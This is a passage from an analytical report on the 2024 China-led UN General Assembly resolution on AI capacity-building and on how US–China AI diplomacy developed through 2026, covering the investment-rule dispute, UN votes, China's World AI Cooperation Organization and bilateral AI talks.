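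The need for help is clear. Guterres said in July 2026 that a third of humanity was still offline. The least developed countries score less than a third as high as developed countries on skills in a UN index of readiness for new technologies. Demand is also growing. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, while access and capacity remained uneven.

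Developing countries have their own reason to want more than access to AI. *An Open Door*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes their fear of a new "digital colonialism" if they cannot adapt or build models themselves, and says they increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese partners. A ministry with no AI staff and no better offer would gain little by refusing Chinese training just because China might profit from it later.

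The donor's motive still matters because it affects who gets help and what they are taught. A donor looking for customers has reason to favour large middle-income economies over the poorest countries, where the Secretary-General found that private investors see the least return. A company also gains more from teaching people to use its products than from teaching them to manage without them.

China has accepted a standard that would address this second concern. According to Guo, China's progress report calls access to technology the starting point and independent development the goal. The number of training places and workshops is a poor measure of progress towards that goal. Better evidence would be whether a country can run, repair and replace its AI systems after the donor has left, or at least whether officials use their training. The Secretary-General's financing report has one figure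 on the use of training, from a German programme for policymakers. More than 87 per cent of the programme's graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, but the report does not give the number of graduates.

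## What American support meant for relations with China

Speaking to reporters on 1 July 2024, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its role in the resolution but also said it should lift its limits on investment in Chinese technology. Observers could therefore cite his remarks as evidence for very different accounts of what American support meant.

### How governments and the press interpreted the adoption

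In *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, an Associated Press story carried by Fortune and ABC News, Lederer (2024) gave the most hopeful account, that the two rivals had begun to cooperate. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) instead called the resolution "largely symbolic" and described a "tug of war" in which each side was trying to write the rules and portray the other as a destabilising force.

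These accounts are compatible. The two governments cooperated by sponsoring each other's resolutions, but neither had to change any policy as a result. They were also competing for the same audience, developing countries.

In May 2024, Lynch quoted two analysts on China's appeal to developing countries. Fernando Marani of New York University called the draft's language on the North–South divide "music to the ears of the global south". Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said China's wider argument was that the United States wants to keep its technological dominance, while China wants to share the benefits. An American vote against help for poor countries would have supported that argument. This may be why the Biden administration sponsored the text after the sanctions language was removed, although no American official is known to have said so.

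The American mission presented the resolution as serving American aims. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said on 2 July that the negotiations had produced a text that would "further the vision and approach" the United States had set out in March. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024), issued on the day of the March adoption, described that approach as including promoting equitable access to AI, managing its risks, protecting privacy and guarding against misuse. The July text deals with access at length and mentions risks and misuse, but it leaves out privacy. Evans was therefore right about much of the wording, but China had chosen the subject, and the State Department had seen no need for another text on it.

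Razdan, writing in the South China Morning Post, called the adoption "a diplomatic win for Beijing". That is fair, since China's own resolution had 143 sponsors, including the United States, its main rival. China received most of the public credit, and the United States got wording it could accept.

### Chinese summaries of the text

Chinese accounts of the resolution are mostly accurate but selective. China Daily reported "over 140 countries saying yes", which sounds like a vote, but the number refers to sponsors. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło translate a summary from China's UN mission, which lists human-centred AI, help for developing countries, a stronger voice for them in AI governance, and an open and fair business environment. All of these have some basis in the resolution, but the translated passage leaves out human rights and the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

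The mission also said the consensus showed that most states agreed to strengthen "global governance" of AI. This overstates the agreement, because the Assembly resolved to strengthen cooperation on capacity-building and mentioned AI governance only once, in a preamble paragraph about developing countries' participation.

In a September 2024 statement, China urged all governments to carry out the resolution and called for an AI governance framework based on "full respect for national policies and practices". The General Assembly had asked more narrowly that capacity-building take account of developing countries' policies. China was thus using the resolution to promote a version of the sovereignty principle that it had failed to get into the text.

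Errors also appeared outside Chinese state media. Razdan quoted the resolution as calling for a "free" business environment, but the word in the text is "fair". The difference matters because "free" suggests no restrictions, whereas a government can defend a restriction as fair.

### The dispute over paragraph 6

China has used the sixth operative paragraph against the United States more directly than any other part of the resolution. In that paragraph, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On 21 June, ten days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing.

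Fu argued, roughly, that the Treasury's rule conflicts with a text the United States had just sponsored, because the Assembly wants a business environment that excludes and discriminates against no one, and the rule would deny Chinese companies some American capital for being Chinese. *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Fu emphasised inclusion and said American actions do not "align with that principle". He also warned that such measures could divide the world into separate standards and rules for AI.

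The first step depends on a broad interpretation of the clause. The Assembly did not define a "business environment" or say which differences in treatment count as discrimination. The clause covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and the whole resolution excludes military AI. A government that restricts investment because of military risks can therefore argue that the clause does not apply, but this argument is incomplete because the same chips and models often have both civilian and military uses.

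The second step is the strongest. The rule singled out China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so it clearly treated Chinese companies differently from, say, Indian ones. Whether the difference was justified is still disputed.

The Treasury's rule was meant to carry out Executive Order 14105, which Biden signed in August 2023. In the order, Biden argued that advances in these technologies could strengthen China's military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities, and that this threatened American security. He also argued that American investors often provide management help, contacts and access to talent as well as money. On this view, the rule discriminates by security risk, as arms export controls do. China rejects this view, and the resolution contains no test for settling the disagreement.

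The conclusion is even weaker if Fu meant that Washington had broken a promise. The clause creates no legal duty, and the same phrase was already in the March resolution, adopted when the US chip controls were 17 months old. The United States evidently saw no conflict between the phrase and the controls, and China knew about the controls when it sponsored the March resolution. The July resolution did not stop the Treasury from issuing its final investment rule in October 2024.

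Fu's argument works better as political criticism. By sponsoring the resolution, the United States endorsed a phrase that China can quote whenever Washington announces a new restriction. But the phrase applies to every country, so Washington can quote it too. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments planned to discuss subjects including American companies' access to the Chinese market in a new "Board of Investment".

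### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two governments had already argued about the restrictions in May, when senior delegations held preliminary talks in Geneva while their diplomats in New York were negotiating the resolution. Both sides were worried about military misuse of AI. Lynch reports that a US National Security Council spokesperson said afterwards that the American side had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Beijing said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

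About seven weeks later, both governments sponsored the July resolution without having settled either complaint. They could do so because the text contains no accusation of misuse against any country and no judgment on whether export controls are legitimate. Such ambiguity is harder to maintain in a bilateral meeting, where each side can ask the other directly what it will change.

The Geneva exchange also suggests that Fu's criticism in July was not a sudden reversal. But Chinese diplomats seldom connect AI with American power in formal UN speeches. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło counted 412 links between AI and other themes, and only eight were to "hegemony", the West or the United States. One exception was Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement in September 2024 that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

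### American and Chinese positions at the UN since July 2024

In 2024, the United States and China each sponsored a UN resolution on AI led by the other. Neither is known to have done so since. The closest they have come is the August 2025 resolution that created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance.

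The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, supported it but said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted robust capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not force a vote on it. At the same meeting, however, it demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The American delegation was evidently willing to stand alone that day, so its restraint on AI was a small but real concession.

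By then Donald Trump had replaced Biden, and American policy on AI at the UN had changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration criticised international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and for the growing Chinese influence within them. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration preferred to set standards by exporting American AI. Countries that build on American chips, models and software also adopt many American technical choices without the need for a UN text.

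Military AI shows the change most clearly. In July 2024, Fu said China broadly supported plans for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The United States voted for one later that year, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, which an Assembly committee approved by 166 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the other four opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States also opposed a second text, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions.

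In February 2026 the United States turned against the scientific panel it had allowed the Assembly to create. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American delegate Lauren Lovelace as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members and warned of the influence of "authoritarian regimes". The panel has two American and two Chinese members, so the selection did not obviously favour China.

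American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China on the panel, but they won't necessarily support every UN text on AI. In late November 2026 the Second Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that both the United States and the European Union objected.

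Like China's 2024 resolution, the Russian draft excluded military AI and said that human rights must be respected, but this wording was not enough to win Western support. The draft also dealt with a harder subject, the UN's role in AI governance, which the negotiators had largely kept out of China's resolution. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December.

### China's own AI organisation

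China has meanwhile built an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. It had 38 members by August. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first member to approve the agreement, and said the organisation would focus on practical partnerships and capacity-building in the Global South.

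The organisation has some of the same supporters as the 2024 resolution. Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and Fu had presented the draft resolution on behalf of all five. The organisation's 38 members are far fewer than the resolution's 143 sponsors, but this does not show that support for China has fallen, because joining an organisation is a larger commitment than sponsoring a non-binding text.

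The new AI cooperation organisation fits awkwardly with what China said in 2024. Wang Yi told a meeting that September that governments must establish an AI governance mechanism "within the UN framework" that involves all countries. The organisation promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is independent of the UN and has its headquarters in China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres evidently did not see it as a threat, since he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of President Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

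ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. In 2024, by contrast, 104 states had sponsored both powers' resolutions, and neither power had objected. The same article quotes a Chinese position paper of July 2026 that calls on countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty", so China was again promoting a principle it had given up in the negotiations on its resolution.

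### Direct talks in 2026

While the two governments drifted apart at the UN, they began negotiating with each other about AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and in Washington in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Officials had prepared the agreement during trade consultations the previous weekend, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

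The two governments announced their AI dialogue under different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise match closely. The difference is harmless, but it resembles what happened in 2024, when each government could sponsor the same wording and explain it differently at home.

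The plans for the dialogue are more practical than anything in the July resolution. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, before the next round of talks, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without agreed rules for alerts, officials might disagree during an emergency about whether an incident was serious enough to report.

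Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The United States had voted against both UN texts on military AI a year earlier, so it was more willing to agree to such a principle directly with China than through the UN. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) supports this interpretation, reporting that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

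The older dispute over chips and export controls continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved.
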